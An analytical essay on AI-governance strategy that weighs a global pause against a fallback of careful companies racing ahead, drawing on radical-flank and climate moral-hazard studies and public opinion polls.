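Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks that the pause probably won't happen and that everyone will then depend on Plan C, in which careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Plan C requires those companies to be full of people who worry about alignment. A campaign that persuades those people to leave could therefore make Plan C more dangerous, even if it makes Plan A a little more likely.

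Whether such a campaign is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the fallback is. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, *s* the risk of catastrophe with one, and *r* the risk without one. Suppose the campaign raises *a* by Δ but also raises *r* by δ. It reduces the total risk if

Δ(*r* − *s*) > (1 − *a* − Δ)δ.

The table gives illustrative figures for a campaign that raises the chance of a pause from 5% to 10%, assuming the risk with a pause is 10%.

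| Risk under the fallback | The campaign helps if it adds less than |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 4.4 points |

Someone who thinks the fallback is nearly hopeless should accept a lot of damage to it for a better chance of a pause, while someone who thinks it will probably work should accept almost none. The people in the dispute fit this pattern. Alexander gives a very good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working. The programmer Oliver Habryka told him it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to 12 months.

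Zvi accepts that Plan C would suffer if everyone who is worried about alignment followed SURA, but he doubts that a few more resignations would harm it. Reasonable calls to stop might even help Plan C by alarming the people who carry it out. He also denies that most people in the field support SURA.

The fallback could also damage the chance of a pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic call for America to win the race. The tone is completely different, but in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) thinks the two plans are "basically the exact same thing". In both, the good side builds powerful AI as fast as it can, so that it has time to do what is needed before the bad side catches up. The comparison overlooks what each side would do with its lead, but a rival can't see that in advance. Chinese officials watching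 an American company carry out Plan C would mostly see it going faster, which is unlikely to persuade them to stop.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one, in which a leading company stops its frontier training and moves the staff involved to alignment and product work. If nobody follows, it resumes training. It loses some time but keeps its staff and most of its ability to carry out Plan C.

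Irving also disputes the idea that companies will agree more easily to stop on condition that their rivals stop than to pause alone. A company that makes a conditional promise has to decide whether its rivals really have stopped, usually from ambiguous evidence, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone for three months can define the pause to suit its own teams and begin the next day. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, such a pause would also test whether rivals respond.

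### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

Campaigners often hope that a demand for a ban will make regulation look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, if the radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always the same, and a second group in the same movement, which varied in how radical it was. People supported the moderate group more when the other group was radical, because the moderates then seemed less radical and were easier to identify with.

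In the experiments, the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical demands. Most people who want to ban superintelligence pursue a radical demand by ordinary means, such as books, open letters and bills in Congress, though a few have blocked doors or gone on hunger strike. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a more extreme demand will by itself make audits look moderate.

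In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to about 53%. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else that week could have contributed to the change.

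Both studies measured support for organisations, and greater support for Friends of the Earth does not by itself change the law. A more serious problem with the comparison is that some of the best-known moderates in the AI debate are the AI companies themselves. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil both want less fossil fuel, so if one makes the other more popular, their shared cause benefits. But if a call for a ban makes Anthropic look sensible, it may strengthen the people the radicals want to stop. Leahy and Gabe complained of something like this in 2023, when supporters of responsible scaling policies presented the policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

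If campaigners call only for a halt, companies are free to present their own voluntary policies as the moderate alternative. Campaigners can partly avoid this by also naming the moderate measures they support. For example, saying "We want a halt, and until we get one we want inspectors with the power to block training" makes an inspection law look moderate.

### Whether a fallback weakens the will to stop

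Supporters of a halt fear that good safety plans will make people less willing to stop, a kind of effect economists call moral hazard. Climate researchers have had the same worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If people think there is a technical fix, they might stop trying to cut emissions.

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested whether learning about putting particles in the atmosphere makes people do less to cut emissions. They gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to contribute real money to reducing emissions. Those who had learned about the particles contributed more than those who hadn't, apparently because the idea frightened them.

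A reassuring fallback may weaken support for prevention. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, gave 984 American adults information about ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Learning about some of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions, though other effects sometimes partly offset this.

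Most AI safety plans are more like carbon removal than like putting particles in the atmosphere. A promise to test every model before release, for example, sounds comforting. A plan to race to build frontier AI first and have it solve alignment is less comforting, and might make people more eager for a halt. If the climate results apply to AI, a safety plan's effect on support for stopping depends less on how good the plan is than on whether it makes the danger seem smaller.

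Fear of moral hazard can also do harm when the hazard doesn't exist. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player could use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The others kept contributing even when that player used geoengineering. But the players who could use it expected the others to contribute less, so they held back a tool that would have left everyone better off. An AI safety researcher who hides a promising method because it might make people complacent could be making the same mistake.

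These results apply only partly to frontier AI. They concern members of the public, many of whom already had views about climate change and could do something about it themselves. Hardly anyone can do the same about frontier AI, which depends on a few companies and governments. The most important moral hazard is that ministers will put off a treaty because experts tell them alignment is going well, or that a board will approve a training run because the safety team is good. An experiment on the public can't measure either risk. Company boards also have a financial reason to believe good news about safety, so the hazard may well be greater for them than for the public.

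### What the public wants

Polls suggest that many people see no conflict between stopping and regulating. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait and 73% supported robust regulation. Those figures add up to 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both, and as many as 64% could have.

Support for slowing down is also broad. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In 2026, according to Rodriguez, two-thirds of Americans across the political spectrum thought AI was moving too fast. None of these figures measures how strongly people feel, or whether they would still want a halt if they had to give something up for it.

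Some people in AI safety are nervous about involving the public at all. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says they treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once woken. She disagrees, and thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow development down. The polls give her some support, since public opinion looks fairly steady and cautious. But badly designed rules can also do other kinds of harm, such as causing the move to military development that Bostrom warned about.

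These polls can't show whether calling for a ban helps or harms the campaign for safety rules, because they didn't test how hearing about one affects support for the other. A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by asking two groups whether they support independent audits, with one group first reading a proposal to ban superintelligence. Another two groups could be asked whether they support a ban, with one first reading about a company's safety plan. The results would be more useful to campaigners if the pollster also tested legislative staff, who see many such proposals and have more influence over what happens to them.
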